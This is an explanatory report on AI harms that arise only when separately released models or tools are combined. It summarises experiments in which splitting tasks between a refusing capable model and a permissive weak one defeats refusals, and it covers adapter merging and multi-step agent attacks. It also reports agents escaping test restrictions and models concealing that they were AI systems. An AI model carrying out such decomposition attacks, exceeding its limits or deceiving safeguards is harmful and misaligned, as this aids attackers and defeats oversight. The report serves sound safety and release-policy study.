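# Judging AI model releases when harm arises only from combining separately released models

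## What is a combination harm, and why is it hard for release decisions?

A combination harm is a harm that several separately released AI models or tools make possible together but none makes possible alone. It is a problem for AI safety because developers, and the governments that have begun to regulate them, mostly judge models one at a time. A developer can test a new model, find it acceptable and release it without considering what other companies have released or will release.

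Most of these models are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and produce text or code on request. They are useful to almost anyone, including people with bad intentions, and developers worry most about models helping with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons.

For example, one model might be very capable but trained to refuse harmful requests, while a weaker model answers anything but handles hard questions poorly. Someone who wants a program that seizes control of other people's computers gets a refusal from the capable model and broken code from the weak one. Each model looks acceptable on its own, but harm arises when the same person uses both.

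### How a developer decides to release a model

A release decision is the choice of whether to make a model available, and in what form. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted on a website or app, available to other programs through an interface (an API), downloadable, and fully open, with training data and code included. The most important boundary here is between API access and downloading. At the first four levels, the model stays on the developer's computers, where the developer can monitor its use and cut off people who abuse it. At the last two, the developer hands over the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. A model has open weights when anyone can download, run and alter them.

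Before choosing, the developer measures what the model can do. Some tests are standard sets of tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Others are red-teaming exercises, in which people or automated systems act as attackers and try to get harmful help from the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, cautions that a red team's failure to find a risk does not show that the risk is low. It adds that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed.

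The developer also trains the model to refuse harmful requests and can filter the inputs and outputs of a hosted model. Refusal training leaves much of the underlying ability in place. A small number of harmful training examples can undo the training, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI.

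Thresholds link test results to release decisions. Many developers have published commitments of the form "if a model can do this, then we will take these precautions first". Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, company leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. Bengio and colleagues found no established way for anyone to validate a developer's judgement of acceptable risk before release.

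These procedures can stop a release. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The stated concern was how this one model behaved. It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour.

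Some release decisions do take other models into account. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes how the American developer decided to release the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and retrained the models to see how dangerous a hostile user could make them. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already posed. The company was treating the existing models as alternatives to Inkling, so Inkling adds little risk if a criminal can get the same help elsewhere. But a combination harm comes from using models together, so the existence of other models makes a new release more dangerous.

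### Three conditions

A component is one separately released model, add-on or tool that forms part of a combination. Privacy law offers the most useful starting point for defining precisely when components produce a combination harm. In *Beyond Disclosure*, KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) give an everyday example. A person confides in a friend, the friend mentions the matter at a dinner, and a guest repeats it to the person's employer. No single conversation is remarkable, but the information does damage once it reaches the employer. They call a harm compositional when every step is necessary and lawful in itself, but the chain as a whole breaks the norms under which the person first shared the information.

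Their subject is European data protection, so applying the definition to AI releases takes some adaptation. Three conditions result:

1. Each component passes its own test, meaning a test of that component alone.
2. Each component is needed. Without it, the harm does not come about.
3. The whole fails. Together the components do something for which a developer would have held back a single model.

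The capable model and the weak model can meet all three. The capable model passes because it refuses harmful requests, and the weak model passes because it isn't capable enough to do serious harm. Task decomposition, which means splitting a task into parts that different models can handle separately, defeats both protections. Many harmful tasks combine a hard but harmless part with an easy, harmful one. An attacker can ask the capable model for help with ordinary programming problems, then have the weak model turn the solutions into the attack. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) reports that combining real models this way produced harmful outputs far more often than using either model alone.

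Whether a case meets the first condition depends on the test used. If the capable model's developer had tested it alongside the weak model, it might have failed, and the harm would no longer count as a combination harm, so the condition has to specify a test of the component alone. KC and colleagues meet a similar difficulty in their main example. A cancer survivor, whom national law allows to keep the diagnosis from insurers, mentions it to a chatbot that has a memory feature. The same chatbot later helps to fill in an insurance form and drafts answers that mention regular hospital visits, and the insurer's software raises the risk rating. Some step in this chain may already have been unlawful, but KC and colleagues argue that a reviewer could find that out only by reconstructing the entire chain, and a reviewer of one step at one company has no reason to do so. The same argument applies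 well to AI releases, where the capable model's developer sees some programming questions and the weak model's developer sees nothing if that model runs on the attacker's own computer.

The word "necessary" applies more loosely to models than to the steps in a chain of gossip. Several weak models may be able to do the same job, so if one disappears, the attacker can download another. The attack then requires some model that fills the role, but no particular one. Withholding a model therefore prevents the harm only if the attacker has no substitute for it.

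### Neighbouring problems

Combination harm is easily confused with cumulative harm, in which each component adds a share of the harm that testing it alone would reveal. KC and colleagues give the example of two systems with weak security. Two are worse than one, but anyone who inspects either can see the weakness. Successive AI releases can also cause cumulative harm. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can compound into a substantial total even when each release looked acceptable. Stricter tests of single models are a sensible response to cumulative harm, but they do much less about combination harm, because the capable model may refuse every harmful request and leave nothing for a stricter test to catch. A case can involve both kinds of harm, as when a weak model sometimes succeeds at a harmful task alone but succeeds more often with a capable model's help.

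Jailbreaking tricks a single model into complying with a forbidden request, for example by disguising the request in the prompt. It exploits a defect that the developer can try to repair. When misuse combines two models, there may be no such defect. Jones and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly aligned model, one that never produces a malicious output, can enable misuse.

An attacker can also split up a task and give all the pieces to the same model. Jones and colleagues credit Glukhov and colleagues (2023) with observing that some harmful tasks break down entirely into harmless ones, which no refusal mechanism will stop. But a model that refuses harmful requests will reject any piece that is openly harmful, such as turning working code into an attack. The attacker can give that piece to the weak model, which will accept it.

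Accidents among AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a web browser, differ from the combination harms discussed here. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their restrictions during an internal cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. KC and colleagues recount how some agents left notes in a shared file store, where agents working on other tasks found them, until the store became an improvised message board for discoveries and exposed credentials. Nobody had asked the agents to do this, whereas in the combination harms discussed here a person chooses the components and directs them towards a goal. The agents were also working inside one company's test, and that company could watch them and shut them down, while separately released components have no common owner who could do the same.

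### Why timing matters

Suppose the capable model comes out in January, when no weak model is good enough to use its help. Its developer tests it carefully, including in combination with existing weak models, and correctly finds no danger. In July another company releases a better weak model, and the attack now works. The capable model has not changed, and the July model may also look harmless if its developer tests it alone.

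Jones and colleagues conclude that developers should keep testing for as long as a model is in use, because any new release could unlock new risks. Tse and colleagues argue more broadly that changes in a model's surroundings can significantly alter its risk even if its capabilities stay the same. Both points are hard to reconcile with a one-time release decision.

The consequences of discovering a harm late depend on how the capable model was released. If it is a hosted service, its developer can still tighten the filters, restrict certain uses or withdraw the model, though this is hard when the requests look like ordinary programming questions. A developer that has released the weights loses these options. Tse and colleagues call open-weight release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. Hosting platforms can take the files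 down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual misusers, but determined people will have kept copies. The developer also can't make anyone install a safer version. If a model turns out to be too dangerous after its weights are public, the remaining option in Tse and colleagues' scheme is a response by the wider ecosystem, such as patching vulnerable software faster or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

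The weak model usually cannot be recalled either, and it may comply with every request even if its original developer trained it to refuse some. A skilled team can remove the refusals from an open-weight model and publish the result, and Tse and colleagues point out that ordinary users can then download it. A developer who plans to release a capable model should therefore assume that a model without refusals will be available. How good that model will be in a year or two is uncertain, so a decision to release open weights depends partly on forecasting models that do not exist yet.

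Some developers release models in stages. Z.AI gave GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group and to API users, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Staging lets a developer see what others release in the meantime, but publishing the weights still can't be undone. Thinking Machines Lab argues that a model held back today may become less risky to release as circumstances change, for instance because defenders have had time to prepare. Holding a model back also delays the benefits of open weights, which let researchers inspect a model independently and let people with few resources adapt it or run it on private data. Developers often weigh these benefits against marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do without it, but the marginal risk of one component in a combination changes whenever another component is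 released.

### An older version of the problem

Governments have long faced the same difficulty with information. The mosaic argument is that a harmless-looking piece of information should stay secret because it is revealing when combined with other pieces. US agencies use this argument to resist requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to government records, subject to exemptions. A federal appeals court accepted the reasoning as early as 1972 in *United States v. Marchetti*, a dispute over a former CIA officer's writings.

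US rules on classified information cover a similar case, called compilation. An official may classify a collection of individually unclassified items if the collection reveals an additional connection that the separate items do not.

Law is useful here because officials and judges have spent over fifty years deciding cases about pieces that are harmless alone but harmful together. They have had to settle who judges whether the pieces fit together and what to do about pieces that are already public. They have also had to deal with an argument that, without some limit, would justify withholding almost anything, since nearly every fact could complete some harmful whole. Similarly, a capable model could be the missing component in any number of schemes. The parallel is closest for open weights because they, like published documents, can't be taken back. The developer of a hosted model can still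 change or end access once the danger becomes clear, which a censor can't do after publication.

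## What happens when two models that pass their own tests are used together?

The most direct evidence of harm from combining models comes from experiments that Jones and colleagues ran in spring 2024 and presented in 2025 at ICML, a machine learning conference. They paired commercial models that usually refuse harmful requests with weaker open-weight models and measured how often each pair completed a harmful task. One pair wrote deliberately flawed code in 43% of cases, while neither model alone did so in much more than 3%. Other pairs showed far smaller increases, and some of the weak models often completed harmful tasks on their own.

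### The threat model

A threat model is a precise description of what an attacker has and wants. Here the attacker has a set of models, *M*. Giving a prompt *x* to a model *m* produces an output *o* = *m*(*x*). The attacker also has a test, *r*, which gives *r*(*o*) = 1 if the output is the harmful thing the attacker wants and 0 if it isn't. At each turn the attacker uses the models, prompts and outputs so far to choose the next model and prompt. The attacker wins as soon as *r*(*o*) = 1, even if all the earlier outputs were harmless, and loses if this doesn't happen within *N* turns.

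If *M* contains a single model, or several copies of one, this is ordinary misuse of one model. A second model helps the attacker only if it can do something that the first can't or won't. The attacker would still be stuck at the harmful step if both models refused it, or at the hard step if both were too weak, so the experiments pair a model that can do the hard step with one that will do the harmful step. Jones and colleagues suggest that models with different tools, information or specialisms could also complement each other, but they did not test this.

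Jones and colleagues call a model safe for a given task if it fails to accomplish that task by itself, which is how they think developers test in practice. They considered a stricter-sounding definition, under which a model is safe if it always refuses to produce malicious output. A spell-checker would then count as unsafe, because it corrects harmful text without refusing. A powerful new model would also count as safe as long as it refused, however much it helped someone who was also using a weak model.

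The attacker must also be unable to do the task unaided. Otherwise the definition is trivial, because someone who has already written a malicious program can ask any model to copy it out. Jones and colleagues see two realistic cases of a limited attacker. The attacker may want to automate the work, and so have to fix a single strategy in advance, or may face a task that no human could do. They mostly study automation, so their results measure what a fixed strategy achieves, and a skilled person who adapts to each answer might do better.

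### Two controls

A high score for a pair could have other explanations, so the experiments include two controls. In the first, a single model attempts the whole task once, to rule out that one of the models could do it alone.

In the second control, a single model handles all the parts of a divided task. Dividing a task often makes it easier and can make a request look more innocent. If one model did just as well after the division, the attacker would not need a second, and the experiment would be evidence about dividing tasks rather than combining models. The improvement can be attributed to the second model only if the pair outperforms both controls.

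### Vulnerable code

The first task was to write a program that works but contains a deliberate security flaw. An attacker might try to slip such code into a widely used open-source project and exploit it later. The test set had 100 programming questions with three possible flaws each, making 300 cases.

The capable models were Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, listed from most to least capable. The weak models were three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and two models from Mistral. The number in a name such as "70B" gives the model's size in billions of parameters. The researchers decided in advance that the capable model would do the ordinary programming and the weak model would add the flaw. OpenAI's GPT-4, which was not being tested, judged the results. An answer counted only if the program worked and contained the flaw.

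| Weak model | Alone, one attempt | Alone, divided task | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2% | 3% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 17% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 16% | 31% |

Claude 3 Opus scored 0% on both controls. The margins of error, given as one standard deviation, are at most about three percentage points.

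The Llama 2 70B result is the strongest of all the experiments. The pair succeeded in about 128 of 300 cases, while Llama alone succeeded in ten at best. Refusal rates support the proposed explanation. Claude 3 Opus refused every time it had to produce the flawed code. Llama 2 70B mostly lacked the ability to do the task, since it refused only 3% of the time when the task was divided and still succeeded in only 3% of cases. Its 2% score when asked for everything at once is less clear evidence, because it refused almost half the time and the score might have reflected those refusals.

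As the weak model in the combination, Llama 2 13B did worse than the smaller 7B model, probably because it refused about 84% of the time even when a Claude model had done the programming. A weak model's refusals can therefore block this attack, unless the attacker has removed them first.

The results for the two Mistral models support the claim less. Each wrote flawed code in about a quarter of cases without help, and a developer who tested either one for this ability would have noticed. Pairing Mistral 7B with Opus doubled its success rate. That increase is serious, but it is closer to cumulative harm than to combination harm because Mistral 7B fails its own test.

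Mixtral gained little from any partner. With Haiku it scored 24%, slightly below its own single attempt. With Opus it gained six points, though some of that may be chance, since both figures have margins of error of nearly three points. The gain looks larger against the divided-task control only because dividing the task lowered Mixtral's score, so the fairer comparison is with the model's best result alone.

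Jones and colleagues conclude from these figures that the danger grows as either model improves, but the weak model seems to matter much more. Llama 2 70B had a 39% success rate with Haiku, the least capable Claude, and only 43% with Opus. If Anthropic had withheld Opus and released the other two, an attacker using Llama 2 70B would have succeeded almost as often. Swapping Llama 2 70B for the 13B version cut the success rate with Opus from 43% to 4%, although the smaller model's refusals explain part of this. A better weak model also doesn't always produce better results in combination. Mixtral did slightly better than Mistral 7B when each was used alone, but much worse when each was combined with Opus.

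### Explicit images

The second task was to produce realistic nude images of adults in described scenes. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 makes good pictures but refuses nudity. Stable Diffusion v1.5, an open model, accepts such requests but often produces unrealistic images and ignores parts of the description. In the combination, DALL-E 3 generated the scene and a version of Stable Diffusion edited it.

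The researchers used three sets of 100 descriptions. For everyday activities, the pair succeeded 14% of the time, compared with 4% for the better control. The rates were 30% and 2% for unrealistic settings, such as outer space, and 54% and 12% for yoga on a beach. DALL-E 3 alone never exceeded 1%. It had no editing function available at the time, so the researchers could not run the divided-task control on it.

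Each set has only 100 cases, so the error margins reach five points, but the gains for the last two sets are far larger than that. The results are also useful because the researchers labelled every image themselves instead of relying on an AI judge. They worked in shuffled order and without knowing which system had made each image.

### Hacking scripts

Writing a working hacking script is harder to divide by hand because the harmless part has no obvious end. For this task, Jones and colleagues automated the decomposition. The weak model proposed related but harmless problems, the capable model solved them, and the weak model used those solutions as examples when attempting the original task.

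Success rates on the 130 tasks were low throughout. Mixtral's rate was 11% alone and 22% with Claude 3 Opus, or roughly 28 scripts instead of 14. Mistral 7B's rate rose from 2% to 5% with Claude 3 Opus, but that is a difference of only about four scripts, too few to support much of a conclusion. The three Llama models could not be included because the capable models' solutions were too long for them to process.

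Claude 3 Haiku succeeded in 4% of cases when asked directly, but in 11% when it handled every part of a divided task itself, partly because it refused much less often. The second control is meant to detect this kind of gain, which involves no second model. Using Opus as a helper raised Haiku's score only to 13%, a difference well within the margin of error. Mixtral with Haiku's help did better, at 18%. Jones and colleagues take this as a reason to test a model alongside both stronger and weaker ones, since either kind of partner may add capabilities.

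### Manipulative posts

In the last experiment, the models read a social media user's past posts and wrote three new ones meant to lower the user's opinion of a named politician. In 100 cases the posts targeted one user, and in another 100 the same posts had to influence two users at once. The experiment used only one pair of models, Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Opus, because the long post histories made it slow to run.

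With a single target, Mistral 7B alone succeeded 47% of the time. Dividing the task raised that to 68%, and adding Opus raised it to 72%, so most of the improvement came from dividing the task. With two targets, the figures were 18%, 25% and 34%. Jones and colleagues describe the benefit of combining the models as growing from 5% to 33%. Those are relative gains over dividing the task without adding Opus, and the absolute gains are about four and eight percentage points.

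These numbers are weak evidence about real persuasion, because the histories came from accounts run by a Russian disinformation operation rather than genuine users, and GPT-4 stood in for the readers. Mistral 7B also can't count as safe on this task, since it succeeds nearly half the time on its own.

### How much the limits matter

The code and hacking tasks were synthetic too. Claude 3 Opus wrote them, and each fits in a single script, whereas a real attack usually involves finding a target, adapting to its defences and avoiding notice. Jones and colleagues accept that the tasks vary somewhat less than tasks written by people would. Opus may also have written tasks that suit its own abilities, which would inflate the results for pairs that include it.

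Using GPT-4 as judge is a more obvious weakness. The coding experiment produced 12,000 outputs, too many to pay security experts to check, and some of the researchers struggled to judge correctness without AI help. They argue that a judge's mistakes should affect single models and pairs about equally, and that the same weak model often writes the final answer in both conditions. That argument is less convincing for the flawed code, because the final program may contain much of Claude's work and GPT-4 may favor better-written code. Still, a preference for tidy code seems unlikely to explain a jump from 3% to 43%, and the image experiment, which used human labels, also found an increase.

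Jones and colleagues made only mild attempts to jailbreak the Claude models, and they suspect that stronger jailbreaks would beat combining models on some tasks. So the experiments do not show that combining models is an attacker's best option. They respond that an attacker has limited skill, and that combining models would still work if jailbreaking became difficult or impossible. The second point was a prediction in 2024 about future safeguards.

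The results may also understate the danger. An attacker could have the weak model query the capable one repeatedly and adjust to its answers, or could train the weak model specifically to exploit a stronger one. Jones and colleagues call their figures a lower bound for this reason.

### Tests on newer models

All the language models in these experiments are now old. The closest later test is in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025), which also pairs a small open-weight model with guarded commercial ones, including GPT-5. It uses 50 multiple-choice biology questions that the guarded models mostly refuse and the small model mostly gets wrong. GPT-5 gave the right answer about 1% of the time when asked directly. When the small model divided up the questions and assembled the answers, the rate rose to about half.

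Brown and colleagues also compared the combination with jailbreaks, a comparison that was missing in 2024. Against GPT-5, the best jailbreak succeeded on 19% of the questions, far below the combination. Against models that refuse less, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, jailbreaks did slightly better than the combination. These results support the forecast that combining models becomes more attractive relative to jailbreaking as refusals improve. Dividing up a question also lowered accuracy when the capable model would have answered it directly, so the benefit comes from getting past refusals and not from extra effort on the problem.

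Fifty questions is a small sample, and Brown and colleagues selected them because the weak model failed and the guarded models refused. The size of the gain is therefore weak evidence of how often combining models would help with harmful tasks in general. Answering a multiple-choice question is also very different from causing harm.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested more recent systems against a slightly different attack, in which a harmful task is split into pieces. The study used seven AI agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and 253 harmful tasks such as data theft and financial crime. Six of the seven agents refused around nine in ten of the tasks when given them whole, and completed almost none. When the tasks arrived in pieces, the same six refused far less and completed between 43% and 68%.

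In each of these runs, another model divided the task, but a single agent carried out all the pieces. The results confirm that dividing a task still gets past the refusals of 2026 models, but they don't show that a second model adds anything to the execution. GPT-5.6 Sol completed fewer of the divided tasks than the smaller GPT-5-mini, and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute this to overthinking. So more capable models are not necessarily more useful to an attacker, at least in this setting.

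Neither study repeats the 2024 coding experiment, so there is no direct update of the 43% figure. An open model can also gain lasting capability by training on a guarded model's answers. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that open models trained on harmless answers from guarded ones closed about 40% of the gap in a dangerous capability. They closed more of it with each newer guarded model.

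### Testing again after release

Jones and colleagues recommend re-testing a model as others appear. The coding experiment gives an idea of the work involved. Its three capable models and five weak ones make 15 pairs, and a sixth weak model would add three more. Groups of three or more models would add further cases.

A developer would still have to decide what to do after a bad result. Jones and colleagues give the example of a model whose only strength is explaining information. It could help an attacker by simplifying complicated material so that a weak model can use it, but the same explanations could help a programmer find and fix a security flaw. They think developers should weigh the benefits of such an ability against its risks, including those that appear only when someone combines the model with another.

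## Which other combinations of models and tools have been shown to add danger?

AI agents can operate specialised biological software and can combine a series of permitted actions into a harmful result. There is much less evidence that an attacker needs several models to do harm, because few studies include the single-model controls that Jones and colleagues used. Threat reports describe criminals and state-backed groups using several models, but they can't show that one model alone would have failed.

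### General models with biological design tools

Biological design tools are programs, many of them AI models trained on biological data, that predict how a molecule will behave or propose a new one. They speed up work on vaccines and medicines, but some could also help someone design a weapon. Using them takes skill because the user has to pick the right tool, prepare the data, run the software and interpret technical output. A general language model can do much of this work. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, warns that the two technologies together may have capabilities that testing either alone would miss. The warning rests largely on consultations with experts, so it gives no estimate of the effect's size.

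Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested part of this claim for the research organisation RAND. They set up seven models as agents, four commercial and three open-weight, and first asked them 61 questions about which tool suits which job. Thirty-two of the questions named only a general function, such as generating protein structures, and six of the seven agents got more than 80% of them right when choosing from 53 tools. On the other 29, which described a specific project with some potential for harm, many scores fell to between 30% and 70%. Refusals and content filters explain some of the drop, but the agents also did worse on the questions they answered.

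The agents then had to run two tools themselves, one that makes predictions about viral proteins and one that designs new proteins, with ten attempts at each version of the instructions. Many of the agents that accepted the prediction task had high success rates, and their failures often came from a single mistake that a person checking the work might have caught. On a harmless test protein, the open-weight models did about as well as the commercial ones, although the task was too basic to reveal a gap in more advanced skills. On most of the tasks involving viruses, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 refused or a filter stopped them.

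Lee and colleagues also varied the amount of biology in the instructions to imitate users with different levels of expertise. The extra detail did not reliably help, so the agents' success at these basic steps depended little on the user's knowledge. This gives some support to the worry about non-experts.

The study shows that agents can carry out the early steps, but not how much danger the pairing adds. No human novice tried the tools without an agent for comparison, and nobody tested in a laboratory whether the designed proteins work. Lee and colleagues also did not determine whether a user could get around refusals by switching between strict and permissive models, the combination that matters most for release decisions.

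It is also doubtful whether these tools meet the first condition for a combination harm, that each component passes its own test. Lee and colleagues picked them because an earlier risk index had already ranked both among the tools most in need of attention, based on their maturity, availability and potential for misuse.

Withholding such a tool might not help for long either. The Frontier Model Forum expects that agents may become able to approximate restricted tools from published papers and open software. In *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools*, Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found that safeguards built into the tools were ineffective against current agents, largely because several models concealed or misrepresented that they were AI systems.

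### Trials with novices

Tests of agents leave out the person who would be using them. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave people with little biology experience difficult problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. In one condition, participants could freely use several models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the control condition, they had only the internet, with AI search features switched off. Ten participants without a science background took the written tests, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47 with science and programming experience did the coding tasks.

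The novices with models did better on seven of eight problem sets. Zhang and colleagues report that they were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this is an odds ratio, which slightly overstates the gain. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, slightly more than threefold. The novices with models also beat experts without AI help on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison.

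The trial was partly a response to Jones and colleagues, and it let participants compare and combine models. But it had no group with access to only one model, so it can't show whether having several models helped more than having one. The results for models working without a human suggest that several were often unnecessary, since anyone who copied a good model's answers would have done better than the average participant. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49%, while novices with several models scored 25%. On a broader set of laboratory questions, the scores were 61% and 42%.

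The one clear exception was *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very hard questions, on which the novices scored 28% and the best single model scored 21%. However, a few participants had found some of the questions online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on that test early. The novices' advantage could also have come from their own searching and judgement.

About 90% of the participants with access to models gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. This may be because capable models seldom refuse, in which case an attacker has little need for a second, more permissive one. But participants could also switch to another model whenever one refused, which may be why so few reported trouble. A group restricted to one model would have shown which explanation was right.

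Good answers from a language model don't necessarily lead to good laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices did laboratory work, some with language models and others with only the internet. Of those with models, 5.2% completed the full workflow, against 6.6% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the groups were of similar size, only four or five people in each finished, too few to rule out a moderate effect. Exploratory analyses suggested that models helped people get started and get further through the procedures.

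The result surprised many experts, who had predicted a larger effect, according to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* by Active Site, which ran the trial. Active Site describes the result as a snapshot of mid-2025 and expects it to change as models improve and connect to specialised biology software. The models of late 2026 are far more capable, so the trial is weak evidence of how much they would help a novice.

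### Merged models and adapters

People can also combine models by changing their weights. An adapter is a small file of changes to a model's weights, usually made to teach the model a style or a skill. Merging blends the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them. Both methods are common with open-weight models because they are much cheaper than training a new model.

Two adapters could each pass a safety test alone but fail it together. If *W* is the original weights and *A* and *B* are the changes in the two adapters, one developer tests *W* + *A* and another tests *W* + *B*, but a user can run *W* + *A* + *B*, which neither has tested. In a simplified example, a model keeps refusing harmful requests until some internal signal falls by half. If each adapter weakens the signal by 30%, the model still refuses with either one installed. With both installed, the signal falls by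 about half or more, depending on how the effects combine, and the model may stop refusing.

Whether this counts as a combination harm depends on what the developers measure. If they only count refusals, they will find nothing wrong with either adapter, but if they measure the internal signal, they would find that each does part of the damage. The harm would then be cumulative, and better tests of single adapters might catch it.

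The measured results concern a simpler problem, that extra training can weaken a single model's safety behaviour. *SafeMERGE* (2025) uses merging to remedy this, but only in selected layers (the successive stages of a model's processing). It compares this approach with an earlier method, SafeLoRA, which adjusts an adapter's changes to fit the directions in which safety training moved the original model. The tests covered several generations of the open-weight Llama and Qwen models.

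In these cases the danger doesn't depend on a combination, because testing the retrained model alone would reveal the damage. Merging is part of the repair, so combining weights can also make a model safer. It is unclear from these results whether separately published adapters that are safe alone often disable refusals when combined. The arithmetic of merging makes this plausible, but it is the weakest of the cases here, and a developer would have little basis for estimating how often it happens.

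### Agents with several tools

An office assistant built on a language model might have one tool that reads the customer database and another that sends email. A company could sensibly approve each tool, but together they allow the assistant to email the customer list to a stranger.

*ChainFuzzer* (2026), a study of security flaws in agents, explains why such sequences are hard to foresee. The programmer fixes the order of the steps in an ordinary program, but an agent's language model chooses each tool during the task, fills in the details and uses the result to decide what to do next. The sequence can therefore differ between runs even when the requests are similar. One tool's output often becomes another's input, so a flaw may appear only when the two run in succession. The supplier of a single tool can't list all the sequences in which it might be used.

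Attackers can also plan a sequence of tool actions that each pass a safety check but together achieve a harmful goal, as *STAC* (2025) describes. These attacks can have more immediate consequences than harmful text because the agent can directly alter files, databases and other systems. *AgentLAB* (2026) includes such attacks in a benchmark for agents, using tasks that an agent would reject if asked for them outright. The attacks apply task decomposition to actions, as in the tests by Kothamasu and colleagues.

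The attack in *AgentLAB* combines two models. GPT-5.1 breaks the task into steps and judges whether the attack has worked, while an open-weight model without refusals writes the requests to the target agent and revises them when progress stalls. The division of labour resembles that in the pairs Jones and colleagues tested. But the benchmark is designed to measure the agent under attack, so it is poor evidence on whether the attacker needed both models.

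These attacks are designed to need several actions, none of which does the harm alone. But they may not need several separately released tools, because an agent that can run any command on a computer may be able to read the database and send the email without a dedicated tool for either. To show that a particular tool mattered, an experimenter would have to remove it and see whether the agent could still complete the attack.

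Whoever runs the agent can see its whole sequence of actions, an advantage defenders lack when an attacker moves between models from different companies. The Frontier Model Forum recommends monitoring agents differently from chatbots because the warning signs may be spread over many tool calls and never appear in a single exchange. Defenders lose this advantage when the attacker runs the agent on a private computer.

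### Open models and Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because it could find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic wanted defenders to secure the most important systems before models with similar capabilities became widely available. The restriction would achieve much less if attackers could already get the same results from weaker models.

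Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap open-weight models recovered much of the analysis behind the flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos. All eight models that AISLE tested on a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system found the error, including one with only 3.6 billion parameters, according to *The jagged frontier of AI security*, an investor's blog post that relays AISLE's figures. Fort concludes that the security expertise built into the surrounding system matters more than the model. AISLE sells a security product, so it benefits if customers believe this.

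The test was much easier than the job Mythos had done. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay reviewing the sceptics' arguments, objects that the small models received detailed help, including which parts of the code to examine and what kind of flaw to look for. Finding those few lines in a large program may be most of the work. The accompanying discussion adds that a follow-up by AISLE rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw but not a more complex one in OpenBSD, another operating system.

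Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* describes a test without such hints. Semgrep, also a security vendor, gave three leading commercial models and two open-source contenders whole files and asked them to find the vulnerability. Each model had eight attempts, and none gave a completely correct answer on the OpenBSD flaw. The open-source Qwen 3.6-plus came closest, naming the right function every time but presenting it as the main finding only once. So AISLE's result did not carry over to the harder flaw when models had to search a whole file, whether they were commercial or open-source.

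These results all come from models working individually, not as a team, so they help in deciding whether one of them could replace Mythos. A team might do better if its members found different flaws, but its results would also include their mistakes. A commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, an online discussion of Fort's article, points out that AISLE's models recognised the flaw in all 18 trials on vulnerable code but raised a false alarm in 12 of 18 trials on safe code.

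Simply pooling such answers would make matters worse. If three models each raised a false alarm on two-thirds of safe samples, independently of one another, at least one would flag a given safe sample 96% of the time, and a majority would flag it 74% of the time. Real models tend to share mistakes, so the figures would differ, but a team needs some way to check its findings, such as testing whether a suspected flaw can be exploited. Fort's emphasis on the surrounding system is reasonable in this respect, although the hints in AISLE's test replaced work that such a system would have to do.

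Individual open models may also catch up before anyone needs to combine them. An article on the legal and security site Lawfare cites an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2026. On structured cybersecurity tasks, Kimi was competitive with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, released one to two months earlier, but it was worse at discovering and exploiting flaws. The tests against Mythos date from spring 2026, and newer open models may well do better.

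### What attackers do in practice

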